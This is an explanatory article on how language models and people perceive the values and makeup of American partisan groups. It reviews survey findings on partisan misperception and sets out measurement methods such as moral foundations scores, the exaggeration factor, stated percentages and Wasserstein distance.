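# What language models believe partisan groups value, and how this affects polarization

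## Partisan groups, their values and what a language model says about them

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask chatbots about politics, including what groups such as Republicans care about. Suppose a chatbot replies that Republicans put loyalty, order and tradition first and worry less than Democrats do about people who suffer. Anyone can check this claim about tens of millions of Americans, because survey researchers have asked large samples of Republicans about these things and published the answers. A researcher can then measure how far the reply differs from the survey results, and in which direction.

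The survey answers give a group's stated values, which are what its members tell researchers about themselves. This standard is imperfect because people may describe themselves as kinder or more principled than they are, and a sample may be unrepresentative. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, drew their participants from visitors to a research website and added a nationally representative survey as a second benchmark because they knew such visitors do not mirror the country. Still, the alternative is to let somebody else decide what Republicans really value, and whether anybody else can do that is the question being studied.

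A partisan group consists of the ordinary people who identify with a party or an ideological camp, not the politicians who lead it. American researchers often include "leaners", people who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) treats partisanship as a social identity, in which people who identify with a party see it as their in-group and the other party as an out-group. Nearly all of the research concerns the United States. Some of it covers Democrats and Republicans, and some covers liberals and conservatives, who overlap heavily with the two parties but are not the same people.

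A question's wording can make it unclear whether it is about a group or its leaders. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares models with surveys. Its sample question is about where "the Democratic Party" stands, while the prompts in its appendix use "Democrats" instead. If a model places the Party well to the left of the average Democratic voter, it may be wrong about voters, or it may have answered about politicians such as senators.

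### What members value and what others think they value

An interviewer can ask a Democrat how much she values respect for authority, how much she thinks Republicans value it, or how much she thinks Republicans believe Democrats value it. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same three levels for political violence: whether she would support it, whether she thinks Republicans would, and whether she thinks Republicans would expect Democrats to.

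A Democrat's survey answer about herself counts toward her group's stated values. Her answer about Republicans is a perception, and any gap between such perceptions and what Republicans report about themselves is a misperception. Her answer about what Republicans think of Democrats is a meta-perception. To check it, a researcher needs Republicans' answers about Democrats, which come from a different survey question and often a different survey. She can also make one error without the other. For example, she might know that Republicans prize order and still be badly mistaken about how they regard her.

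The question to the chatbot is about how it perceives Republicans' values. A researcher can therefore compare the reply with the values Republicans state, to see how accurate it is, and with ordinary people's guesses, to see whether the model is more accurate than people are.

Values are also distinct from policy positions. Graham and colleagues describe the American culture war as partly a disagreement about which moral values to advance and partly a disagreement about which laws would advance them. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey series, has long asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from a government health insurance plan at 1 to private insurance at 7. Someone who answers 7 may care about the sick as much as someone who answers 1, but expect private insurance to serve them better. A language model could therefore place both parties correctly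 on health insurance and still be wrong about what either party values.

Jeoung and colleagues mention the stereotype that Republicans are wealthy, which draws on the fact that Republicans make up a large share of the richest one percent of Americans. But even if everyone in that one percent were a Republican, nearly all Republicans would fall outside it. And we would not know from an accurate figure for Republicans' wealth what rich or poor Republicans value.

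### The moral foundations

Researchers need a common list of values to compare two groups, and one widely used list comes from moral foundations theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put the theory forward in 2004 after reviewing work in anthropology and in cultural and evolutionary psychology. They proposed that cultures build their different moralities on five concerns. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) turned the theory into the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which takes a few minutes to fill in.

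| Foundation | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (or care) | Compassion, sympathy, nurture | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." |
| Fairness | Rights, justice, equal treatment | "Whether or not some people were treated differently than others" |
| Loyalty | Patriotism, duties to one's own group | "I am proud of my country's history." |
| Authority | Tradition, respect, social order | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." |
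| Purity | Moral disgust, the body as a temple | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." |

Psychologists call harm and fairness the individualizing foundations because they concern protecting individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these tie people into groups and institutions.

In the first half of the form, respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The fairness item in the table comes from this half. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with statements, again from 0 to 5. Each foundation has six items, so scores for each range from 0 to 30. Two extra items, one about being good at math, are included to catch people who are not paying attention. Many papers report the average per item rather than the total, and some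 renumber the scale. Jeoung and colleagues count from 1 to 6 and reverse the harm and fairness items, so that a higher number always indicates the answer they associate with Republicans. A high harm score in their data therefore means less concern about harm.

The questionnaire does not fully separate values from policy. One fairness item is about whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and one authority item is about whether men and women have different roles in society. Answers to these items will reflect political positions fairly directly.

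Psychologists have found other weaknesses in the questionnaire. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) review evidence that items meant to measure the same foundation often correlate weakly with each other, especially outside Western samples, and that scores from different countries may not be comparable. They also argue that "fairness" combines two ideas: equality, where everybody gets the same treatment or share, and proportionality, where people get what their effort or merit has earned. Two people who both care a great deal about fairness can therefore want opposite things. Their revised questionnaire measures equality and proportionality separately, so it has six scores instead of five. A study that uses the original questionnaire cannot distinguish between them, whether the respondent is a person or a model.

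### Cohen's d

Suppose one group averages 3.5 on a foundation and another averages 3.0. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how widely individuals vary. Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, expresses the difference in units of that variation:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their own group's average. The half-point gap gives d = 0.5 if s is 1, but d = 1 if individuals differ less and s is 0.5.

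*Not normal* (2026) converts d into the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It is 50% at d = 0, about 64% at d = 0.5 and about 76% at d = 1, so even at d = 1 the member of the lower-scoring group scores higher about 24% of the time. Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects, though *Meaningful Associations Redux* (2025) repeats the warning that what counts as large depends on the question.

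Researchers use d both for the distance between two groups and for the distance between a guess about a group and the group's own answers. Its value also depends on how it is calculated. In one comparison, Graham and colleagues report d = 1.24, but dividing the difference in averages by the pooled standard deviation gives about 0.94. The reported figure matches 2t/√df, a shortcut that uses the t statistic from a significance test. The shortcut gives the same result only when the two samples are about equal in size, and theirs were not.

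### Affective and ideological polarization

Ideological polarization is the distance between the parties' policy positions. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Iyengar and colleagues argue that the two should be kept separate, since people can grow to dislike each other more without disagreeing more, and in some settings hostility has risen while differences on the issues shrank.

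The usual measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a scale of warmth from 0 to 100. In the questionnaire for its 2024 study, ANES (2025) defines ratings above 50 as feeling favorable and warm toward a person or group, ratings below 50 as not caring too much for them, and 50 as feeling neither warm nor cold. Researchers subtract the rating a person gives the other party from the rating they give their own, so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. The gap can widen because people feel warmer toward their own party or colder toward the other, so it is useful to look at the two ratings separately.

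Thermometer ratings of a party may not show how people feel about its ordinary supporters. ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and has since asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) points out that respondents who hear the newer wording may think mainly of leaders and activists, and that a low rating indicates coolness rather than hatred. *Who Do You Loathe* separates the two targets more directly by asking respondents to rate both the opposing party and the ordinary people who belong to it. As alternatives to the thermometer, Iyengar and colleagues list ratings of the other side's traits (generous or mean, open-minded or selfish), questions about whether a parent would be upset if a child married into the other party, and games in which players decide how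 much money to give a stranger whose party they know.

### How a model comes to have a picture of a party

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. What the model produces about Republicans derives from what Republicans, their opponents and journalists have written, not from a description written by developers. Researchers call the model at this stage a base model, and Kang and colleagues describe it as a mixture of voices from millions of authors.

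A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. The best-known method for training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This further training can change how a model portrays a group as well as how politely it replies, so researchers sometimes ask the base and chat versions of a model the same question to find out which stage of training introduced an error.

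A company that offers a chat model to the public usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. A system prompt can set a tone or a task, but it could also include instructions on how to describe Republicans. Deliberately changing how a model portrays a group and hiding the change from users is covert manipulation, whether through the system prompt or training.

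A model estimate is the reply a model gives when a researcher asks it directly what a group believes, as in "Where would you place Republicans on a scale of 1 to 7?" A role-play answer is the reply it gives when told to respond as a member of the group. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, used the system prompt "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and a researcher who then asks about health insurance gets an answer in character. The two can be hard to distinguish. Graham and colleagues had people fill in the moral questionnaire as "a typical conservative" would, which sounds like acting but asks for a prediction. A model given the same wording could produce either an estimate or a role-play answer.

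Kang and colleagues focus on a difficulty specific to role-play. A model playing a Republican might answer as Republicans do, or as outsiders imagine they do. The two answers coincide on many questions, so telling them apart requires questions on which they differ, such as what Republicans think of their own party's willingness to break democratic rules.

An internal representation is the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept. As a model processes text, it converts each word into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per word at each. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fed that model tweets by members of Congress, recorded the numbers, and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the author's party from the numbers alone. Kozlowski and colleagues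 instead took ten pairs of words from opposite ends of a scale, such as good and bad, subtracted the numbers for one word in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences. They then measured other words along the resulting direction.

Tam distinguishes what a probe recovers from what the model outputs when asked which party a tweet's author belongs to. A model can contain information that its answers do not show. The model may also make no use of information that a classifier can extract from it. Testing whether it does takes a further experiment, in which the researcher alters the numbers the probe reads and checks whether the output changes. Tam's labels come from the tweets of sitting politicians, so the direction she finds separates how Republican and Democratic members of Congress write. A probe for what ordinary Republicans value would need different data.

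## How partisans' stated values differ from what people think they are

Americans mostly know which moral concerns go with which side of politics, but they think the two sides differ much more than each side's own answers show. Graham and colleagues measured this by asking people to fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as themselves, as "a typical liberal" and as "a typical conservative".

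Their 2,212 participants were American visitors to the research website Project Implicit; 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. The questionnaire had three versions, each split into two halves (ratings of relevance and ratings of agreement). The researchers gave each person four of these six halves at random. The table shows the average scores on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Foundation and half of the form | Typical liberal, as imagined | Liberals' own answers | Typical conservative, as imagined | Conservatives' own answers |
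|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, relevance | 3.77 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 3.43 |
| Harm, agreement | 3.72 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Fairness, relevance | 3.87 | 3.78 | 2.29 | 3.11 |
| Fairness, agreement | 3.79 | 3.76 | 2.55 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty, relevance | 2.53 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Loyalty, agreement | 1.81 | 1.85 | 2.96 | 2.32 |
| Authority, relevance | 2.36 | 2.44 | 3.41 | 2.88 |
| Authority, agreement | 2.05 | 2.39 | 4.08 | 3.58 |
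| Purity, relevance | 2.06 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Purity, agreement | 1.62 | 1.63 | 3.74 | 3.04 |

On all ten rows, people got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size. Their worst error was about conservatives and harm. They guessed that a typical conservative would score 2.46 on the relevance of harm, but actual conservatives averaged 3.43, and even participants who called themselves strongly conservative averaged 3.23.

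Averaged over all comparisons, people imagined a gap of 1.41 points between the two sides, while the real gap was 0.57. The most extreme liberals and conservatives differed by 0.98 points, so people thought ordinary liberals and conservatives differed more than the extremes do.

These averages pool two benchmarks, and the exaggeration is not the same size in both. Measured against the website's own liberals and conservatives, people imagined a gap of 1.34 where the real one was 0.68, which is about double. Measured against a nationally representative survey of 1,001 Americans, they imagined 1.49 where the real gap was 0.46, which is more than triple. (The imagined figure changes because the national survey used a shorter questionnaire, and only the shared items count.)

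The choice of benchmark also affects which group people seem to misjudge. The table above compares guesses with the answers of visitors to a psychology website, and the liberals among them are probably not typical. Against that benchmark, every guess about liberals is within 0.34, and most of the exaggeration comes from guesses about conservatives. But compared with liberals in the national survey, people underrated liberals' respect for authority and concern for purity by about a point each on the agreement items.

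### Who was most wrong

Liberals made the largest errors. On average they put conservatives' concern for harm and fairness too low by d = 0.98, compared with 0.48 for moderates and 0.34 for conservatives themselves. These d values are rough because they come from the shortcut formula, but the raw scores put the three groups in the same order. On the relevance of harm, liberals imagined a gap of 1.78 between the two sides, moderates 0.97 and conservatives 0.58, while the real gap was 0.57. Conservatives underrated both sides' concern for harm by the same amount, so their estimate of the gap was nearly exact.

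People were also wrong about their own side. Liberals overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness. They also underestimated liberals' concern for loyalty, authority and purity, by more than conservatives did. Conservatives overestimated their own side's concern for loyalty, authority and purity, and underestimated its concern for harm and fairness in every comparison.

Liberals, moderates and conservatives share roughly the same caricatures of liberals and conservatives. Hostility alone would not produce this pattern, because partisans would then flatter their own side and moderates would have no reason to exaggerate. Graham and colleagues suggest that people can always think of allies more extreme than themselves, and may like to set themselves apart from their own side's stereotype.

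All the guesses came from the website sample, whose median age was 28. The researchers point out that its conservatives may be unusual, for example because they live in liberal cities and know liberals well. The ranking of the groups is therefore less certain than the exaggeration itself, which appeared at all seven points of the political scale. The data are also old, since the same team had published the self-reports by 2009. Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality* describes more recent research that similarly found that partisans overestimate how many of their opponents would accept basic moral wrongs.

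### Who belongs to each party and what they want

People associate parties with more than moral concerns. *The Partisan Next Door* (Busby, Howat and colleagues, 2021) sorts Americans' stereotypes of ordinary partisans into those about personal traits, the social groups that make up the party, and political issues. Other researchers have found large errors in what people believe about both the groups and the issues.

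In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups, and compared the guesses with surveys of party supporters.

| Group | Everyone's guess | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 42% | 39% | 46% | 24% |
| Democrats in a labor union | 39% | 37% | 44% | 11% |
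| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 29% | 38% | 6% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 29% | 25% | 36% | 9% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38% | 44% | 33% | 2% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39% | 44% | 38% | 21% |
| Republicans who are evangelical Christians | 42% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40% | 44% | 40% | 36% |

On average, respondents overestimated these shares by 342%. Much of that average comes from rich Republicans, whose share respondents put at 38% when it is 2%, an overestimate of more than 1,600%. Without them, the average falls to about 157%, which is still a large error, though the guesses about evangelicals and Southerners were fairly close.

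Partisans misjudged the makeup of both parties, but they were less accurate about the other party than their own. Democrats overestimated the share of stereotypical groups in the Democratic Party by 214%, and Republicans overestimated it by 306%. Ahler and Sood checked whether respondents were thinking of politicians instead of ordinary supporters. They found little evidence of this, and the guesses would have been inaccurate for politicians too.

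People who misjudge who belongs to a party also tend to misjudge what its members value. In a separate survey of Californians, Ahler and Sood compared the people with the most and the least distorted pictures of who Democrats are. The most distorted group thought that an extra 13% of Democrats took the liberal side on policy questions than the least distorted group did.

For *The Perception Gap*, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) surveyed 2,100 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in the week of the 2018 midterm elections. Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements, and Democrats did the same with a different seven. Each side then guessed what percentage of the other had agreed.

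Overall, partisans thought that about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did. Democrats guessed that 52% of Republicans think properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but 85% did. Republicans guessed that 48% of Democrats disagree that most police are bad people, but 85% did. Some guesses were nearly perfect. Democrats estimated that 47% of Republicans consider Donald Trump a flawed person, and 48% did.

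More in Common, which published the survey, counts a view as "extreme" if the other side would call it that. By this definition, about half of Republicans held an extreme view because they denied that Trump is flawed. More in Common acknowledges that different statements would have produced larger or smaller gaps. The survey shows that each side overestimates how many of its opponents hold views that it finds alarming. It does not measure how far apart the two parties are, because they responded to different statements.

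Both surveys found that people who follow the news closely view the parties less accurately. In the Perception Gap survey, those who followed it "most of the time" were almost three times as inaccurate as those who did so "only now and then". These comparisons are between different people at one moment, so they can't show whether following the news causes the inaccuracy. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) followed the same people through the 2020 election to study how much partisans think the other side hates them. The factors that distinguished people who felt more hated from everyone else were not the same as those that accompanied changes in one person's views over time.

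### Hostility and respect for democratic rules

Partisans' meta-perceptions, or beliefs about how the other side sees them, are also too negative. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other equally. Most members of both parties overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanized them, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, whose Peace and Conflict Neuroscience Lab did the research.

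Some of what looks like a false belief about Republicans could be a general expectation of disapproval, which may have little to do with parties. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2020) ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people, and found that participants expected others to judge their group's behavior more negatively than the others really did. This happened in several kinds of competition but not in cooperation. It also happened when participants predicted the reactions of an unnamed group, or even of other members of their own group. *The general fault in our fault lines* repeats two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using local divisions instead of American parties, and finds the same bias.

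The gap is wider for beliefs about democracy. MIT News' *Facing up to democratic distrust* describes a survey in which the political scientist Alia Braley and four colleagues asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning the other side's rallies or limiting polling stations. Democrats thought Republicans would be willing to take 5.0 of the seven, but Republicans said they would take 1.2. Republicans thought Democrats would take 5.2, but Democrats said they would take 1.5. The people who expected the worst of their opponents were also the most willing to take such actions themselves, so Braley's team then tested whether correcting the belief would help.

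### Are the misperceptions genuine?

Respondents who overestimated how many Republicans are rich may have known little about how common rich people are in general, and believed nothing false about Republicans in particular. People who have only a vague idea of a percentage tend to guess something middling, so they overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. Ahler and Sood's results look a lot like this. The true shares run from 2% to 36%, the average guesses all lie between 29% and 42%, and the errors are largest for the rarest groups. In a separate experiment that Ahler and Sood ran a few months before the survey, respondents also overestimated how common nearly all of these groups are in the whole population.

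Ahler and Sood designed that experiment to test such explanations. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave some of them the same questions as in the survey and others one of three altered versions. Each group had just under a hundred people.

- **Payment for accuracy.** Participants earned five cents, on top of a basic 25, for each guess within five points of the truth. The guesses did not improve, so people were probably not exaggerating on purpose to insult the other party.
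- **Shares that add up to 100.** Participants had to divide a party among all the relevant categories, for example black, white, Latino and other. The typical error, about 23 points, shrank by only about two.
- **National figures.** Participants answered with sliders that started at each group's share of the American population. Their guesses became less accurate. Using sliders explained only part of this, since they raised guesses by about three points in a separate test.

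The test with national figures is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows that Republicans are richer than average can tell which way to move the slider but not how far.

The version with shares that add up to 100 provides better evidence. Participants thought that 29% of Republicans earned over $250,000 and that 19% earned under $50,000. The true figures were 2% and 41%. Vague guessing pulls shares closer together, but it doesn't make the rarer group look like the more common one, so these participants seem to have had a false belief about Republicans. However, only 51 people answered the Republican questions in this version.

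General difficulty with percentages should affect Democrats and Republicans alike, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between their guesses. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were 7 to 11 points higher than Democrats' own guesses. Democrats' guesses about the share of Republicans who are rich were 11 points higher than Republicans' own. These gaps are much smaller than the total errors.

The same doubt applies to the Perception Gap survey. Yudkin and colleagues argue that poor number skills cannot be the whole explanation, because the least politically engaged Americans, who also had the least education, made the most accurate guesses. But someone who answered 50% for every statement would have been off by about 16 points on Republicans and 21 on Democrats, less than the average partisan, who was off by 19 and 27. Independents' guesses averaged 53% and 51%, close to what people would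 produce if they had no idea. The least engaged may have done well because they guessed without leaning either way.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain strong partisans' guesses, because it would have pulled them toward 50%, not past it. The survey's most liberal segment thought that 33% of Republicans held mainstream views, when 66% did. Its most conservative segment thought that 36% of Democrats did, when 71% did. Uncertainty also doesn't explain the guesses of Braley's participants, which were above 5 of the seven undemocratic actions, when blind guessing would have put them near 3.5.

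The moral questionnaire avoids the problem with percentages. If people had been unsure how liberals and conservatives would answer and had guessed closer to the middle of the scale for both, they would have underestimated the gap between the groups. Instead, they overestimated it on every row.

It has a different weakness, which is the word "typical". Ahler and Sood explain stereotypes with a ratio. A characteristic *c* comes to stand for a group *g* when

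Pr(*c* | *g*) / Pr(*c* | not *g*)

is high, that is, when *c* is much more common inside the group than outside it. It can still be rare inside. Suppose that 2% of one party and 0.5% of everybody else owned a yacht. The ratio would be 4, and yachts would make a good symbol of the party, although 98% of its members had none. A participant who answers as "a typical conservative" may be describing the most recognizable conservative instead of the average one. In that case the answer isn't a mistake about the average, because the participant never tried to estimate it. This would also explain why people caricature their own side. It is harder to square with the answers on harm, where the imagined conservative cared less than even strong conservatives said they did.

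People exaggerate in the same direction whether they estimate percentages or rate a typical person. Because the first method's flaw is that it requires percentages and the second's is that it uses the word "typical", their agreement is good evidence that the misperception exists, though neither method gives a trustworthy figure for its size.

People's stated values could also be inaccurate, and this matters most for democracy, because few people will tell a researcher that they would cheat. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* found that more than 80% of Americans call democracy a good system, but only about 27% support democratic norms consistently across questions and years. Most Trump and Biden supporters who reject a strong leader unconstrained by Congress and elections would still let their own president act without explicit constitutional authority in some situations. Bram's *Elitism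 versus Populism* (2025) ran five experiments with politicians and members of the public and found both groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Partisans are therefore probably less committed to democratic rules than they told Braley's team, but their opponents would be right about them only if they were willing to break three or four times as many norms as they admitted.

Self-flattering answers are less of a problem for the moral comparison. If liberals and conservatives overstate their compassion by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. The gap would be misleading only if one side overstated its compassion more than the other.

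Some of the real differences between the two sides are large. In Graham and colleagues' website sample, liberals and conservatives differed by 1.20 points on the agreement items for authority and 1.41 points on those for purity, a d of about 1.3 each. With a gap of that size, a random conservative outscores a random liberal about 82% of the time. In the national survey, the figure was closer to 70%. Policy views have also moved apart. *Visualizing "We the People"* (Schirch and Goldberg, 2026) argues that red-and-blue charts make Americans look more divided than they are, but it also cites Pew Research Center data showing that from 1994 to 2017 the share of Americans with consistently liberal or conservative views roughly doubled and the overlap between the parties nearly disappeared. On democracy, Braley's team found the two parties almost equally unwilling to break the rules, but Democracy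 Fund found that 45% of Democrats consistently supported democratic norms, compared with 13% of Republicans.

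## How to measure what a model believes about a party

Researchers can compare a model's beliefs about a party with survey data, but different ways of asking the model can give different results. A model might place Republicans at 6 on a seven-point scale, estimate that individual Republicans range from 2 to 7, and choose 7 every time it answers as a Republican. Whether it seems to exaggerate the party's views can depend on which of these responses researchers record.

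### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask a model to place a party on a scale. Jeoung and colleagues did this with ten policy items from the American National Election Studies. The survey asks voters to place themselves on each scale, and the researchers asked models to place each party instead. Because replies are partly random, they asked every question 20 times and averaged the results. Often all 20 replies were the same. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, gave identical replies for 19 of the 20 combinations of party and topic. Identical replies show that an answer is stable, but they don't show whether it is right or how much Republicans differ from one another.

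A researcher can instead ask the model what percentage of Republicans would choose each option. These percentages can be compared directly with survey results, and they show both the average answer and the spread.

In role-play, the model answers as a member of the group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used the instruction "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a draft paper, instead used profiles of real survey respondents, had the models answer as each person, and added up the answers by party.

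The last method uses token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before a model produces one, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Suppose that a model asked to place Republicans on a seven-point scale gives "5" a probability of 20%, "6" 70% and "7" 10%. Weighting each option by its probability gives

0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.9

This is more precise than a reply of "6", and it takes one question instead of 20. But the researcher needs access to the probabilities, which the maker of a commercial model may not provide. The 70% is also the chance that the model will answer "6", which is easy to confuse with the share of Republicans who would but may be unrelated to it.

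### Single answers and whole distributions

Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities that the models gave to "heads" and "tails" were far from the ones in the prompt. When the models instead stated the percentages, or wrote out 30 flips in a row, they came much closer. The prompt had given the models the right information, so the error came from the method used to measure what they knew.

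Opinion questions cause the same problem. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, and that a model has both figures right. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will support the policy every time it plays a Republican and oppose it every time it plays a Democrat. A researcher would then record a gap of 100 points where the real one is 20, and might conclude that the model holds a stereotype. If instead 90% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats support the policy, the model will support it in both roles, and the researcher would miss the 30-point gap.

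In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of asking a model how a group would answer survey questions. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times to answer as "an individual selected at random" from the group. They also asked it once for the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

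If the model had been picking people at random, its 20 answers would have varied about as much as the group's. But in many cases all 20 were the same. On average, the standard deviation of the single answers was 0.423 lower than that of the survey answers, while that of the stated percentages was only 0.042 higher. The stated percentages were closer to the survey overall in 77.3% of the combinations and gave a more accurate average in 72.7%. Single answers did better mainly where nearly everyone in a group agreed, because 20 identical answers are then about right.

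Even with stated percentages, the model was less accurate about conservatives than about moderates or liberals. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of a group's average answer was off by 0.147 overall. The error was larger than for moderates by 0.046 for conservatives and 0.065 for the very conservative, but by only 0.008 for liberals and 0.013 for the very liberal. Gong and colleagues tested one model and sorted people by ideology, not party, so these figures may not hold for Republicans and Democrats or for newer models.

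The advantage of stated percentages does appear in other models. Meister and colleagues scored several by total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.550 when the researchers used its token probabilities. The token probabilities did worse than assuming that every option is equally popular, which gives an error of 0.363. When the researchers adjusted those probabilities to be more even, the error fell to 0.273, which suggests that most of the problem was too much weight on one or two options. These scores are averages over groups defined by party, sex, race and country, and some of the prompts included real survey results for similar questions.

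Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, object that the percentages a model states can differ from how it behaves with users. They compared the option a model gave the largest percentage with the option it was most likely to choose when answering as the group. The two differed on 37% of questions about the populations of 66 countries and regions, and on about 28% of a set of questions that included American Democrats and Republicans. Neither method was clearly better at identifying a population's most common answer. Stated percentages scored higher because their spread across the options was more realistic, though still slightly too even.

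If a model states percentages that are too even, they pull a group's average toward the middle of the scale and can make two parties look closer together than the model's other answers would. Single answers can make the parties look further apart if the model always chooses the likeliest option. Finding exaggeration in both the stated percentages and single answers is therefore much stronger evidence than finding it only in single answers.

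The best method depends on the purpose. The percentages a model states are the better guide to what information about Republicans it can produce. To learn what users are told, a researcher should ask the model the questions users ask, in the same form.

### The exaggeration factor

Jeoung and colleagues measure exaggeration with a formula from economists' research on stereotypes:

estimate for group A = (1 + γ) × true mean of A − γ × true mean of B

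Here γ (gamma) is the exaggeration factor. Rearranging the formula shows what it measures:

γ = (estimate for A − true mean of A) / (true mean of A − true mean of B)

The numerator is the error in the estimate, and the denominator is the real gap between the groups. If γ is 0, the estimate is exact. If γ is 1, the estimate places group A twice as far from group B as it really is. A negative γ means the estimate shifts A toward B.

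The formula works for people's guesses as well as models' estimates. The table applies it to three of the scores for conservatives that Graham and colleagues collected from visitors to a research website.

| Score | Guess about conservatives | Conservatives' own answers | Liberals' own answers | Error | Real gap | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, relevance | 2.46 | 3.43 | 4.00 | −0.97 | −0.57 | 1.70 |
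| Authority, agreement | 4.08 | 3.58 | 2.39 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Loyalty, relevance | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.33 |

Loyalty has the smallest error in points but by far the largest γ, because the formula divides by the gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers, which is only 0.12. Only about two-thirds of the participants, roughly 780 liberals and 330 conservatives, rated relevance for themselves, so the margin of error on that gap is also about 0.12. If the real gap were 0.24, γ would be 1.7, and if it were 0.06, γ would be 6.7. We can therefore conclude little from the figure of 3.33 except that the two groups barely differ on this score.

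Averaging γ over many topics doesn't solve the problem, because the topics with tiny gaps dominate the average. The average γ over all ten scores that Graham and colleagues report for conservatives is 1.14, and loyalty relevance alone accounts for almost a third of the total. Dividing the sum of the errors by the sum of the gaps gives 0.83, which is a safer summary.

Whole-number replies make the instability worse. On the election-study item about women's role in society, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. A model that answers "3" for Republicans gets a γ of 0.63, and one that answers "4" gets 4.3. No whole number gives a γ of zero, so a model that always gives the same reply cannot get this item right.

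γ is also worth calculating for both groups. People's guesses about liberals and harm give a γ of −0.40, because they thought liberals cared less about harm than liberals said they did. The imagined gap between the groups equals the real gap multiplied by 1 plus the two factors, or 1 + 1.70 − 0.40 = 2.30. Jeoung and colleagues publish factors only for Republicans, which can hide errors about Democrats. In their survey data, people's placements of the two parties on a liberal-to-conservative scale give a γ of 0.05 for Republicans but 0.31 for Democrats.

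### Wasserstein distance

The exaggeration factor compares averages, and a model can get a party's average right while being wrong about nearly every member. Suppose half of a party answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5. A model that puts every member at 3 has the correct average, but it describes a divided party as uniformly moderate.

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, detects this kind of error. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth, one for each answer option. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. In the divided party, all of the earth has to move two steps, so the distance is 2.

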